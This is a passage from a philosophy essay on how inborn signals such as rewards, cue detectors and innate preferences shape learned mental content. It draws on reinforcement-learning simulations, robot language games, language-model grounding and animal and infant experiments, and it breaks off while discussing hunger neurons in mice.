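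The account of empathy gives another reason to consider how the brain uses an output as well as how it learned it. The predictor that responds to Zoe's stress learned only from the person's own body. If training alone determined its content, its output would always mean "I am stressed", and every response to Zoe would be a mistake. On Millikan's theory, the same output can mean "she is stressed" if, when the gate is open, it goes to a circuit that evolved to respond to other people.

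## Simulations, robots and language models with built-in signals

Byrnes has only reasoned through his model, but other researchers have built systems in which an inborn signal trains a learner. A working system shows that a mechanism is enough to produce a certain kind of learning, but not that brains use it, because a different mechanism might produce the same behaviour.

### Evolving the teacher

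In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated small creatures that had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One rated how good the creature's situation was and stayed the same throughout the creature's life. The other chose actions and learned from the ratings, becoming more likely to repeat actions that had led to better-rated situations. The creatures passed on their networks with random changes, so evolution could improve the ratings without anyone specifying what they should be. Populations that both evolved and learned did better than those that did only one.

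Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish primary rewards, which evolution builds in, from secondary rewards, which are normally learned predictions of primary ones. They note that Ackley and Littman evolved the secondary kind directly. A creature therefore had no way to discover that its ratings were bad. If its network rated predators highly, it would learn to approach them, and selection could act against the rating only through the creature's death. Selection set the standard of correctness, as teleosemantic theories require.

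### Hungry and thirsty

Singh and colleagues asked which primary rewards evolution should favour. They kept reward, which trains the animal, separate from fitness, which measures how well its life went. The best reward function *r*\* is the one that gives a learner the highest average fitness across a range of environments:

*r*\* = arg maxᵣ E[*F*(*h*)],

where *h* is the life history of an animal that learns from reward function *r*, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that life.

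In their main example, a simulated animal lives on a 6 × 6 grid divided by walls. One corner has food and another has water. The corners differ between animals but stay the same throughout a life. The rules are simple:

- Eating stops hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness.
- Drinking stops thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each step.
- Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal can't eat.

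The two corners are at least five moves apart, so an animal that has just drunk has at most a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of reaching the food before it gets thirsty again.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Every life lasted 75,000 steps. The obvious choice is to reward only what fitness counts, with one number for being fed and another for everything else. Many other functions did better than the best of these. The most successful function was this one:

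| State | Fitness gained | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The way the animals learn suggests why a reward for relieving thirst helps. Each animal keeps an estimate *Q* of the long-term reward for every action in every situation. After each step it moves the estimate for its last action towards

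*r* + 0.99 × (the highest *Q* in the new situation).

If only food is rewarding, the first meal raises the estimated value of eating, a later visit raises the estimate for the move before that, and so on. The estimate for drinking doesn't rise until these updates reach it. With the best reward function, drinking immediately raises the reward from −0.05 to −0.01 per step.

That difference of 0.04 has to be about the right size. Suppose a trip to the food and back leaves the animal thirsty for ten steps and brings one meal. Ignoring the small discount for delay, the thirst lowers the total reward by 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 and the meal raises it by at least 0.5, so the trip is worth making. If thirst lowered the reward by 0.4 per step, the ten thirsty steps would lower the total by 4, and the animal would do better to stay beside the water. Singh and colleagues found that some reward functions kept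 animals free of thirst for longer, but those animals ate less.

The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, which a genetically specified circuit could detect in the body. The animal has to learn where the water is, and its learned estimates then guide it between the two corners. We would expect this arrangement from Turner's argument, since the built-in signal needs no access to what the animal has learned.

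The best reward function gives a fed animal twice as much reward if it is thirsty, although its fitness gain is the same and its prospects are worse. This fits poorly with Carruthers's view that pleasure represents adaptive value. He could say that relief from thirst has adaptive value because it makes eating possible, but that wouldn't explain why the thirsty animal gets more reward. I wouldn't rely heavily on this result, because animals were rarely fed, whether thirsty or not, and the exact numbers may have mattered little. Still, it shows that selection for fitness need not produce rewards that measure fitness accurately.

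### Rewards for a limited learner

The best rewards were even less directly related to fitness in two other tasks, one from the same 2009 paper and one that Singh, Lewis and colleagues added in a 2010 follow-up, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*.

In the first, food is inside two boxes. An animal has to open a closed box and eat at the next step, before the food escapes. In one version, the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Under the best of about 54,000 reward functions, a hungry animal found having one box half open less unpleasant than having both closed. Animals with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they had already learned to open them when food appeared. Animals rewarded only for eating had to learn this after the food appeared, and mostly waited beside a single box.

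In the second task, a bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. When it eats a worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, but the bird can't see it from a distance. The bird plans using a model of its world that makes predictions only from what the bird can currently sense, which isn't enough information. The model therefore predicts worms where the bird has found them before.

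The researchers let the reward depend on two things, whether the bird had just eaten and how long ago it had last taken the same action in the same place. The best function was

reward = 0.147 × *fed* + 0.989 × (1 − 1/*c*),

where *fed* is 1 after a meal and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the number of steps since the bird last did the same thing there. Repeating an action after two steps brings about 0.49, and repeating it after 100 steps brings about 0.98. A meal adds only 0.147, even though fitness consists entirely of meals.

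| Reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating and novelty | 408.7 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that a major role of such rewards is to compensate for a learner's limitations. For example, a bird that remembered which corridors it had checked might not need a reward for novelty. The rewards that selection favours therefore depend on the learner as well as on its environment.

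This makes it harder to say what the novelty signal is about. Following it helped the birds because worms were more likely in corridors they hadn't just visited, so on Millikan's theory it might mean that there could be a worm this way. On a theory like Neander's, it would mean that the bird hasn't done this here lately, which is about the bird's own past rather than anything in the corridor.

The researchers chose what the reward could depend on and then searched the possibilities, so the experiments show which of these rewards selection would favour, but not whether mutations could produce them.

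### Learning to see hands

In 2012, Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman published a model that used a built-in signal to learn to see. Infants learn to recognise hands and follow other people's gaze during their first year, but both tasks were very difficult for computer vision systems at the time.

Their model's only innate guide was a detector of what they called *mover events*. A Technion talk abstract defines these as events in which a moving image region touches a stationary one and makes it move or change. A hand picking up a cup produces a mover event, but a waving hand doesn't, because it doesn't move anything else.

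The model then learned in stages:

1. It watched videos of people moving and handling objects, without any labels showing where the hands were.
2. When the detector found a mover event, the model used the moving region as an example of what to look for.
3. From these examples, it learned to find hands in still images, using both their appearance and their surroundings.
4. It also used hands touching objects to learn about gaze. People usually look at what they are picking up, so the position of the object shows which way the face is pointing.

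The model learned better from mover events than from the other cues the team tried. MIT OpenCourseWare slides show that, in still images, it mainly found hands that were handling objects, as we would expect from its training. According to slides from CBMM, a research centre based at MIT, the gaze test used 700 images of eight people, and the model had to judge the gaze of people whose images it hadn't trained on. It mostly learned head direction, which infants also learn to follow before they use the eyes.

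The mover detector plays the same role as the supervisor in Byrnes's predictor, but it trains a visual category instead of a bodily reaction. The learned category can also cover cases the cue misses. A hand lying still on a table can't produce a mover event, but the trained model may recognise it. If the learned state were about mover events, recognising that hand would be a mistake.

We may count it as a success only because the researchers wanted a hand detector. A car that bumps into a box also produces a mover event, and nothing in the model makes this a bad example. In an infant, the missing standard of success could come from evolution, if the mechanism was selected because it helped infants find hands. The learned state would then have the derived function of detecting hands.

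Nobody has shown that infants learn this way. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) presents the idea that human brains use a similar series of steps as a suspicion. Its better-established example is the indigo bunting, which memorises the pattern of stars while still in the nest and later uses it to navigate.

### A rule against built-in meaning

Some philosophers would say that a system with an inborn teacher has not solved Harnad's problem. Taddeo and Floridi hold that an artificial agent must develop meanings for its symbols from scratch. Their zero semantical commitment condition has three parts:

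- **No innate meanings.** The agent must not start with any semantic resources.
- **No imported meanings.** Nobody who already understands the symbols may supply their meanings.
- **Other abilities are allowed.** The agent may have sensors, motors and methods of computation, as long as these aren't already semantic.

Taddeo and Floridi applied the condition to eight proposals, and all of them failed. Harnad's failed because a neural network needs either a teacher who knows the categories or built-in biases and feature detectors, and they count both as semantic help. A mover detector would presumably fail for the same reason.

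Another of the eight used Kismet, a robot head built at MIT. Kismet had drives, such as one for engagement with its surroundings, and tried to keep them within certain limits. A trainer showed it a green object while saying "green", then hid the object until Kismet made a similar sound. Taddeo and Floridi objected that the trainer supplied the link between the word and the object, which they compared to uploading a lookup table. They also thought Kismet had learned only a name for that one object, as someone might call a black dog "Blackie".

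### Robots that name things

Luc Steels claimed in 2008 that robots had already solved the symbol grounding problem. The robots in his field of research have bodies and sensors, and they develop words by playing *language games* without human help once an experiment begins. In one version, the guess game, two robots look at the same scene:

1. Each robot forms categories that distinguish the objects it sees.
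2. The speaker chooses an object and says a name for its category.
3. The hearer guesses which object the speaker means.
4. The robots adjust their words according to whether the guess was right, and gradually come to share a vocabulary.

Taddeo and Floridi reply that the game assumes the robots' categories already mean something, and only shows how two robots could come to share names for them. In Harnad's example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, adding a second learner wouldn't help the first. Paul Vogt, who developed this version of the game, acknowledged the difficulty and said he was assuming that the robots' symbols were meaningful.

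The robots' success at these games also leaves the frog problem unsolved. Suppose a red ball is always on the left and a blue one always on the right. The speaker might use a word for red things while the hearer uses it for things on the left, and the hearer would still guess correctly every time. Swapping the balls would reveal the difference, but other pairs of categories would still fit every game the robots had played.

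Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, objects that programmers decided what counts as success in these games. The robots model part of what language does, but "a model of lactation does not produce milk". Müller thinks Steels may have an answer to an easy grounding problem, that of explaining and reproducing the behaviour and function of meaning. The hard problem is how a physical system comes to mean anything, and Müller thinks solving it would require explaining conscious experience.

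Müller recommends working on the easy problem. I think dividing the issue into an easy and a hard problem leaves out the question of why a state is correct or mistaken. A theory of function is meant to answer that question, which goes beyond reproducing behaviour but doesn't involve explaining what understanding feels like. Such a theory could therefore answer Harnad's question without solving Müller's hard problem.

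### Whether a reward is a meaning

Müller's main criticism of Taddeo and Floridi's condition is that nothing could satisfy it. An agent can use a symbol correctly or incorrectly, and can learn rather than merely change, only if some outcomes count as better than others, so it needs goals. But if somebody builds the goals in, the agent seems to violate the condition.

In 2007 Taddeo and Floridi proposed their own solution, in which a symbol's first meaning is an internal state that accompanies one of the agent's actions. For example, a simple robot might follow a wall because of how its sensors connect to its wheels. They say the action's purpose plays no part in the meaning. Müller replies that giving the robot a purpose would break their condition, but that without one it is no different from a sunflower turning towards the sun, which by their own account has no meanings.

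Whether a built-in reward violates the condition depends on what counts as a semantic resource. Müller notes that plants and single-celled organisms have goals but presumably no symbols with meanings. On that view, having a goal does not by itself supply meanings. The bird in the corridors could start with a reward for eating and still have to learn everything about corridors, as Dretske's rat had to learn about the light.

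On this reading, rewards are among the abilities the condition allows, so a system that has them can satisfy it. But if hunger or pleasure has content of its own, as some theories hold, the reward is already a semantic resource. The agent would then use a meaning it started with to acquire others, which the condition forbids.

Animals would then fail too, because an infant is born with hunger, pain and perhaps an alarm at jerky movement. Taddeo and Floridi avoid this result by applying the condition only to artificial agents. They say we may assume that a human has an innate predisposition to learn language and a community of speakers to learn it from, because their question is how an artificial system could first acquire meanings.

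That is a reasonable question, but the exemption means that failing the condition doesn't show that a system's states lack meaning. If people can have meaningful thoughts with innate help, a robot might too. Taddeo and Floridi also say that a valid solution needs an evolutionary approach. Evolution could satisfy the condition over many generations, since it begins without any meanings and understands nothing. But each newborn would still fail it, because its ancestors' history would already have given its signals content.

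It seems better to ask whether the meaning that needs explaining was built in. If a robot starts with the category "spider", we can't use it to explain how anything comes to be about spiders. A robot that starts with pain and learns about spiders does help explain this, even if we still need a separate account of pain.

### Language models

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the internal states of a language model trained only on text can be about things in the world that the model has never encountered, such as spiders. On their account, for a state to be about something in the world, it must carry information about that thing, and training must have given it the function of carrying that information.

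A language model first learns to predict the next word in existing text, which seems to favour states that track words. Developers then often train it further on people's preferences between possible answers. If people prefer true answers, training can preserve a state that tracks a fact about the world because it helps the model produce them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that next-word prediction alone may sometimes be enough for grounding in limited domains. On their view, having a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

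People's preferences play the same role here as food did for Dretske's rat and raise the same difficulty. People can only prefer answers that *seem* true to them, so the state's function might be to track what they will approve of rather than what is true. The two would differ whenever everyone who judged the answers shared a mistaken belief. A defender could reply that a state with many uses is about whatever those uses have in common, but would then have to show that the model has such a state.

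Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, doubts that the information words carry can easily connect a model to the world, because people so often talk about things that are absent, past or imaginary. The paper instead considers whether a model's states could represent things because relations between the states mirror relations between the things. For example, researchers found that words for similar colours produced similar patterns of activity in models trained on text.

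Such matches are easy to find, so Williams requires that the match help explain why the model succeeds at a task. The pattern might also match the way people use colour words. If that match explains the model's success better, the states are about language rather than colours. Williams concludes that text-only models could represent the world, and that whether they do is an empirical question.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, agree that a correlation or a similar structure doesn't determine content. They don't think a model's lack of evolutionary history rules out content, because on Shea's theory learning can provide functions. But researchers would have to identify the states that carry the content, find which parts of the model use them, and explain how they contribute to success and failure. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that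 larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the similarities others had reported between models disappeared.

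## Behavioural experiments that separate cues from categories

In an animal's normal surroundings, a cue and the category it signals usually occur together, so watching the animal hunt or hide doesn't show which one it reacts to. Experimenters can therefore present the cue without the category, such as a paper stripe that moves like a worm, or the category without the cue, such as a worm that keeps still. Whichever one the animal responds to is the trigger.

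Some predators exploit the same separation between cue and category. Withrington mentions female *Photuris* fireflies, which copy the flashes that females of another genus use to answer males, then eat the males that come. Broadclub cuttlefish instead hide a cue by passing stripes down their bodies as they approach prey, although the stripes make them no less dangerous. *Stealth and deception* (2025) tested whether this works on shore crabs that had never seen the display. The researchers tethered each crab over a treadmill in front of a screen and showed it an expanding ellipse, which looks like an approaching object. When the ellipse stood out clearly from the background, the crabs reacted less often if stripes moved down it than if it was plain or had stationary stripes.

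### Worms and stripes

A worm crawls in the direction of its long axis, and toads rely on this. In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert describes experiments in which flat black shapes circled a common toad at constant speed against a white background. The experiments measured how often the toad turned towards the shape, for example in one minute. Lengthening a shape along its direction of movement made the toad turn more often, while lengthening it across that direction made the toad turn less often. A toad could therefore treat a stripe moving lengthwise as prey but show little interest in the same stripe moving crosswise.

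The rule also holds for stripes that move towards the toad or away from it, though retreating stripes work better. Toads find a small square, which is neither long nor wide, more attractive if it moves in steps, ideally one or two per second.

Biologists call a pattern that releases a particular behaviour a *key stimulus*. Ewert later reviewed the subject in *Neural correlates of key stimulus and releasing mechanism*. The toad's key stimulus is a relation between shape and movement. If a toad's state represents only what triggers it, "small dark moving thing" is too simple a description of its content, which would have to be more like "small thing moving along its own length".

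Etruscan shrews, which hunt by touch, similarly rely on part of an animal's shape. According to *The neurobiology of Etruscan shrew active touch*, they attack a plastic cricket but not other plastic objects of the same size. When experimenters glued extra jumping legs onto crickets, the shrews became confused and attacked quite differently, but extra heads did not have this effect.

A toad eventually stops responding to a dummy it has seen many times. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, found that a new dummy could sometimes revive the response, even though all the dummies had been about equally effective at first. They suggest that losing the response keeps toads from repeatedly approaching leaves that move in the wind. Repetition alone can make an animal stop responding, so the toad need not have learned that the dummy was inedible.

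### The gull's red patch

A herring gull has a yellow beak with a red patch on the lower half. Its chicks peck at the patch, and the parent regurgitates food. Niko Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard gull heads with patches of different colours and counted the pecks. The experiment became a standard example of an innate preference, in this case for red.

In Tinbergen's original data, however, the chicks had pecked most at a *black* patch. Tinbergen later attributed this to having shown them the red patch more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures. Machteld (2013), a former student of the biologist Carel ten Cate, describes how ten Cate acquired the old data sheets and noticed that they didn't match Tinbergen's published accounts. Students on ten Cate's course then suggested repeating the experiment.

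ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, used replicas of the original heads. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, it was not the favourite, because the chicks lost interest in it. When they showed all the heads equally often, the chicks pecked most at red, and the ranking of the other heads stayed the same. Tinbergen's correction was therefore about right, although he had never done the experiment that he later described.

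Gull researchers still use dummy heads. In *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication*, one-day-old yellow-legged gulls heard three recorded calls of a parent arriving with food and then saw a dummy head nod. According to the paper, the number of times chicks peck is closely related to how much their parents feed them. Pecking at a red patch therefore brings food only when the patch belongs to a parent rather than a dummy.

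### Trigger and content

The experiments show only what triggers the gull chick's and the toad's states. A state can be about something other than its trigger, so the results don't establish that the chick's state is about a red patch or the toad's about a moving stripe.

Suppose a toad turns towards a paper stripe 30 times. Its state was correct every time if it represents a small thing moving lengthwise, as Neander's theory implies, and mistaken every time if it represents prey. Both theories predict the 30 turns, so the count doesn't favour either. If the toad ignores a worm because the worm is moving the wrong way, that doesn't settle the question either, since the toad has either missed some prey or correctly registered that nothing was moving lengthwise.

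Any theory that allows for error should predict mistakes like these. An animal can detect prey only through signs of prey, so anything with the right signs will fool it. Withrington takes the biologists to mean that a toad that turns towards a small moving stimulus recognises it *as prey*.

Lookalikes can trigger learned signals in the same way. In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli* (2025), chicks learned that dishes topped with a model fly contained a mealworm, while dishes topped with a model wasp contained nothing. The experimenters then put mealworms under models that combined features of both insects. One of these models was identical to the wasp, so a chick couldn't tell there was food until it opened the dish. Hesitation would show that the wasp's appearance had become a trigger, but not whether the chick's state was about wasp-like models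 or about the absence of food.

Experiments can provide less direct evidence about content. They may show that very different cues produce the same response, which is easier to explain if the response is about something the cues have in common. They may also show whether an animal makes fewer mistakes with experience.

### Chicks and the stuffed hen

Imprinting, by which a young bird learns whom to follow, is easy to study in chicks because researchers can hatch them in the dark and control everything they see before a test.

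Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and their colleagues gave such chicks a choice between a stuffed jungle fowl hen and a scrambled one, made of the same parts in the wrong arrangement. The chicks preferred the intact hen, although they had never seen a hen before. But they showed no preference for a whole hen over a hen's head mounted on a box. Horn's group concluded that the chicks were responding to the arrangement of features in the head, and that the heads of other birds, or even of predatory mammals, might attract them too.

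*Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* points out that this conclusion relied mostly on failures to find a preference, which are weak evidence because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. Its experiments therefore tested the role of the head more directly.

Genes also affect how long the preference lasts. *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* compared three breeds, using a running wheel to measure how far each chick ran towards an intact or a scrambled hen. In the first five minutes the chicks preferred the intact hen, with no significant difference between the breeds. Over the whole test, two of the breeds showed no clear preference.

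The innate preference influences imprinting but does not determine what a chick will follow. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* reports that chicks can learn to prefer a conspicuous object after only 15 minutes and have imprinted on plastic cylinders and computer screens. Chicks form stronger preferences for things they would have approached anyway. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, found that newly hatched chicks spontaneously approach things that are red or large, two features that distinguish adult birds from chicks. In *Distinct early-life mechanisms of quantity discrimination in domestic chicks*, 35 chicks each spent their first day with seven red plastic balls, which makes chicks strongly attached to them.

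Horn's group often exposed chicks to a rotating red box. The chicks preferred the box when tested soon afterwards, but by the next day their preference had shifted towards the stuffed hen. The innate preference had grown stronger after the learning began, even though the chicks had no experience of hens.

On Millikan's account, a chick that follows a red box is making a mistake. The imprinting mechanism has the function of producing a state that picks out the chick's mother, so the learned state has the derived function of picking her out. On Neander's account, the innate preference is about a head-like arrangement of features, which the box lacks. Her theory covers only sensory states, so the state that the chick learned from the box would need a separate explanation. The later shift towards the hen fits Millikan's account well, because it makes chicks more likely to end up following a hen.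 But selection could have favoured a preference for heads because it has this effect, even if the chick's state is only about heads.

### Newborns and faces

Human newborns also seem to prefer faces. In an experiment by Goren and colleagues, which Johnson and colleagues repeated and extended in 1991, babies turned their heads and eyes to follow a moving head-shaped outline with a simple pattern drawn on it. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, newborns only a few hours old follow a face-like pattern further than a scrambled face, a blank or an upside-down face.

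Johnson and John Morton explained this with a *two-process theory*. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes its two parts:

- **Conspec** is an innate mechanism below the cortex that responds to the rough geometry of a face. It makes the baby look at faces.
- **Conlern** is a system in the cortex that learns to recognise faces from what the baby looks at.

Conspec therefore supplies the learner with good examples of faces, as the mover detector did for hands in Ullman's model. A crude cue is enough for this.

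The main alternative is that newborns don't have a face detector. Their visual system might simply prefer patterns with more in the upper half, as faces have. The evidence is mixed. *Origins of Knowledge* reports that newborns follow faces better than other top-heavy patterns, but *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* says that their preference extends to top-heavy geometric shapes. *Face detection mechanisms*, a review, recommends two control patterns, an asymmetric arrangement and an upside-down face, which has the same brightness and detail as an upright one.

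This dispute matters for content because it concerns what selection favoured. If the preference evolved because it directed babies to faces, then on Millikan's theory the newborn's state can be about faces, and a baby that stares at three dark blobs is mistaken. If the preference is only a side effect of how the eye and brain handle patterns, finding faces is not its function, and the baby hasn't mistaken the blobs for anything.

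Comparisons with other species favour an evolved face detector. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* tested newly hatched chicks and human newborns with the same images and found that both preferred a face to visual noise with similar properties. The chicks had never seen a face, whereas human newborns usually have before they are tested. *Face detection mechanisms* adds that inexperienced tortoises also prefer face-like patterns. Tortoises don't look after their young, so if they inherited the same detector, its content is unlikely to be "someone who will look after me". "Face" or "animal" fits all three species better, although "three blobs in a triangle" fits them too.

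### Monkeys, toy snakes and flowers

A toad responds to its cue without training. The monkeys in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (Cook and Mineka, 1989) did not fear toy snakes at first but learned this fear easily from other monkeys.

The first experiment used 22 rhesus monkeys that had grown up in a laboratory and had never encountered snakes or flowers. Cook and Mineka filmed two other monkeys reacting with terror to a live snake and a large toy one. They then edited the film so that the same terrified behaviour seemed to be a reaction either to a smaller toy snake or to artificial flowers. The experiment went as follows:

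1. Each monkey had to reach over an open box to get food. The box contained a wooden block or, depending on the monkey's group, a toy snake or flowers. All the monkeys reached quickly and showed little distress.
2. Over three to four weeks, one group watched the snake films and the other watched the flower films, in 12 sessions.
3. The monkeys took the reaching test again. Those that had watched the snake films now hesitated in front of toy snakes and showed signs of fear, such as grimacing or clutching the cage. Those that had watched the flower films still reached over flowers without trouble.

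In the second experiment, 20 monkeys watched films with both a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. One group saw a monkey that seemed afraid of the crocodile and calm with the rabbit, and the other group saw the reverse. The first group became afraid of the crocodile, but the second group didn't become afraid of either toy. The fear of the crocodile therefore depended on seeing a monkey that seemed to fear it, not just on seeing a frightened monkey. Flowers aren't simply hard to learn about either, because monkeys in an earlier experiment learned that flowers signalled food about as quickly as they learned that toy snakes did.

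These results are a problem for the simplest version of Byrnes's short-term predictor. If watching a frightened monkey sets off the viewer's own alarm, the films provided the same teaching signal for flowers as for snakes. The monkeys saw 144 frightening scenes in all, with six in each film and two films per session. Even a learning rate of 0.02, a tenth of the rate in the spider example, would have strengthened the link from flowers to alarm to 1 − 0.98¹⁴⁴, or about 0.95. Either the rate for flowers must have been close to zero or something else prevented the link from forming. Byrnes could say that an innate snake detector draws attention to snakes, but the monkeys evidently paid enough attention to flowers to learn that they signalled food. Genes seem to supply the alarm and also influence which things can become linked to it.

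That influence must depend on some cue, but Cook and Mineka could not determine which one. The brain might contain a built-in picture of a snake, or it might respond to features that dangerous animals share. People report more fear of animals that they find slimy or that move suddenly, but the toys were not slimy and could not move. Cook and Mineka suggested testing other reptiles, such as turtles, which never preyed on monkeys. If monkeys learned to fear turtles just as easily, the cue would cover more animals than the dangerous ones that supposedly made it useful.

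There is also hardly any direct evidence that crocodiles preyed on rhesus monkeys, and the fear of toy crocodiles might have spread from a fear of snakes because the two animals look alike. To apply a theory that derives content from past benefits, we need to know what the benefits were, and we can't learn that from a behavioural experiment.

*Prefrontal influences on the function of the neural circuitry underlying anxious temperament* reports that rhesus monkeys take longest to reach for food near a real snake, less time near a fake one, and the least time near a neutral object. Perhaps their fear is about snakes and a fake is weaker evidence of one, or perhaps the fake has fewer of the features that trigger the fear.

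### Brothers, sisters and step-siblings

The clearest test of whether a signal follows a cue or a learned concept comes from human families. People can't see genetic relatedness directly, but they usually help their siblings and find the idea of sex with them disgusting. Both reactions make evolutionary sense, because siblings share genes and children whose parents are close relatives are less healthy on average.

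Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, argued that the brain uses two cues to estimate how closely another person is related to you. One is seeing your own mother care for a newborn, who is then very probably your sibling. Younger siblings weren't alive to see this care given to older ones, so they rely mainly on the second cue, which is how long the two children lived together while growing up.

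They also argued that these cues must be innate. To learn which cues indicate relatedness, the brain would have to compare them with people's actual relatedness, which it needs the cues to determine.

More than 600 people answered questions about their families. To measure altruism, the researchers asked 154 of them how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Others rated or ranked how disgusting they found sexual contact with a sibling, or how wrong they thought incest between other people was. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the number of years the siblings had lived together.

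| Measure | Without the newborn cue | With the newborn cue |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Sexual disgust, ranked | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Sexual disgust, rated by men | 0.24 | −0.18 |

A correlation of 0.41 means that time together accounted for about 17% of the differences in altruism. People who had the newborn cue were more altruistic, scoring 8.5 out of 16 on average, compared with 7.0 for people without it. Among those who had the cue, the number of years together made almost no difference. Lieberman and colleagues estimate that 14 to 18 years together have about the same effect as the newborn cue.

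They conclude that the brain combines the cues into a single estimate for each person, which they call a *kinship index*, and uses it for both altruism and sexual aversion. When the better cue is present, the other has no effect. If each cue affected these reactions separately, their effects should add up.

This pattern is evidence about what the index represents as well as what triggers it. Watching a mother nurse a baby has little in common with sharing a house for 15 years, except that both used to indicate that someone was a sibling. If the index is about kinship, it makes sense that the brain relies on the more reliable cue when it has both. The view that a signal is about its cues would make the index about "a baby with my mother, or a child I have lived with for years", which doesn't explain why these two belong together or why one should override the other. Since only kinship explains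 the design, the pattern favours Millikan's and Shea's theories over that view.

Neander's theory can probably accept the same content. Your mother normally nurses a baby because it is her child, so the system can respond to kinship by way of the cue. A spider's venom, by contrast, doesn't cause the movement that triggers the spider detector. The theories that disagreed about the spider may agree here, because kinship causes the cue and is also what made the response worthwhile.

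Step-siblings and adopted siblings can grow up together, which is a cue of kinship, without being genetically related. Lieberman and colleagues had data on 22 pairs in which the younger sibling knew that the older one was a step-sibling or adopted. The number of years they had lived together still predicted altruism, with a correlation of 0.38. It also predicted men's sexual disgust in 16 such pairs, with a correlation of 0.47. The altruism could be simply because people may help anyone they have known for a long time, but that wouldn't explain the disgust. If the index is about kinship, it misrepresents these siblings as genetic relatives, even though the younger one correctly believes they aren't.

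Among people with older siblings, however, beliefs about relatedness predicted altruism even after controlling for years together, and predicted it better than years together did. These beliefs didn't predict any measure of sexual aversion. A learned concept therefore seems to affect how much people help their siblings but to have little effect on sexual aversion.

The samples of step-siblings are small, and all the evidence is correlational. The researchers didn't observe who had seen their mother with a newborn. They assumed this of anyone who had lived with a sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain they shared a mother, so the measure included a belief. They reply that the two criteria together predicted altruism better than either did alone.

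Later findings are mixed. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* also found that living together mattered more than genetic relatedness. But *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found that years spent living with a sibling of the same sex affected disgust and moral judgement, while years with a sibling of the other sex did not. Lieberman and colleagues had found the opposite for moral judgement, as their theory predicts, because only siblings of the other sex pose a risk of inbreeding. The *Fitness Costs* study had too little data to explore the reasons.

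### Can learning correct the cue?

Experience can change some innate responses. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, calls these defaults and distinguishes them from biases, which remain but which people can override with effort. As an example of innate responses changing, mammals innately dislike bitter tastes, but children who eat broccoli dipped in sugar can come to enjoy it plain.

Newborns prefer top-heavy patterns, but by three months babies prefer only faces. According to the two-process theory, the older baby has gained a better detector in the cortex, while the original detector, Conspec, remains active throughout life and still responds to its crude cue. The newborn's preference therefore only looks like a default that learning replaces. On this theory, learning corrects the baby's behaviour but leaves the innate signal unchanged.

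Fear of snakes can also depend on earlier experience. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes an experiment in which monkeys first watched another monkey behave calmly around snakes. When they later watched a frightened monkey, they acquired little or no fear. Once a fear exists, it may be hard to change by thinking about it. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, propose that fear depends on an evolved system, centred on the amygdala, that responds automatically and is "relatively impenetrable to cognitive control".

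Young vervet monkeys provide better evidence that learning can correct a mistake. Withrington notes that they give eagle alarms for many harmless birds and snake alarms for things that only look like snakes, but become more accurate with age. The simplest explanation, as with Bergman's frog and the pellets, is that the eagle alarm was about eagles all along. Schulte could reply that the alarm's content changed with its triggers, but that doesn't explain why the triggers narrow towards eagles.

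Correction of this kind requires some sign that the response was wrong. An animal that eats something poisonous feels sick, and a bird that attacks a dummy gets no food. But nothing a person can feel indicates that a stepbrother is unrelated, because treating him as a brother does harm only by reducing how many copies of the person's genes survive. The argument that people can't learn the cues to kinship from experience therefore also implies that experience can't correct their responses to those cues. People can find out whether they are related to someone only by being told, and in Lieberman and colleagues' data, knowing this made no detectable difference to their disgust.

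## Neural recordings of innate circuits that respond to learned things

Behavioural experiments show what an animal reacts to, but not which of its brain cells respond. When genes specify a group of cells, neuroscientists can record from those cells to see whether things the animal has learned about come to affect them. They can also look for the feedback that keeps such responses accurate. People seem to lack this feedback for their responses to step-siblings.

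### Hunger neurons at the sight of food

Some neurons in the hypothalamus make agouti-related protein (AgRP) and are especially active when a mouse is short of food. Switching these neurons on makes a mouse that has eaten its fill start eating voraciously, and silencing them makes mice stop eating. The neurons respond to hormones that reflect the body's energy stores, so researchers expected them to become less active gradually as a mouse digested its meal.

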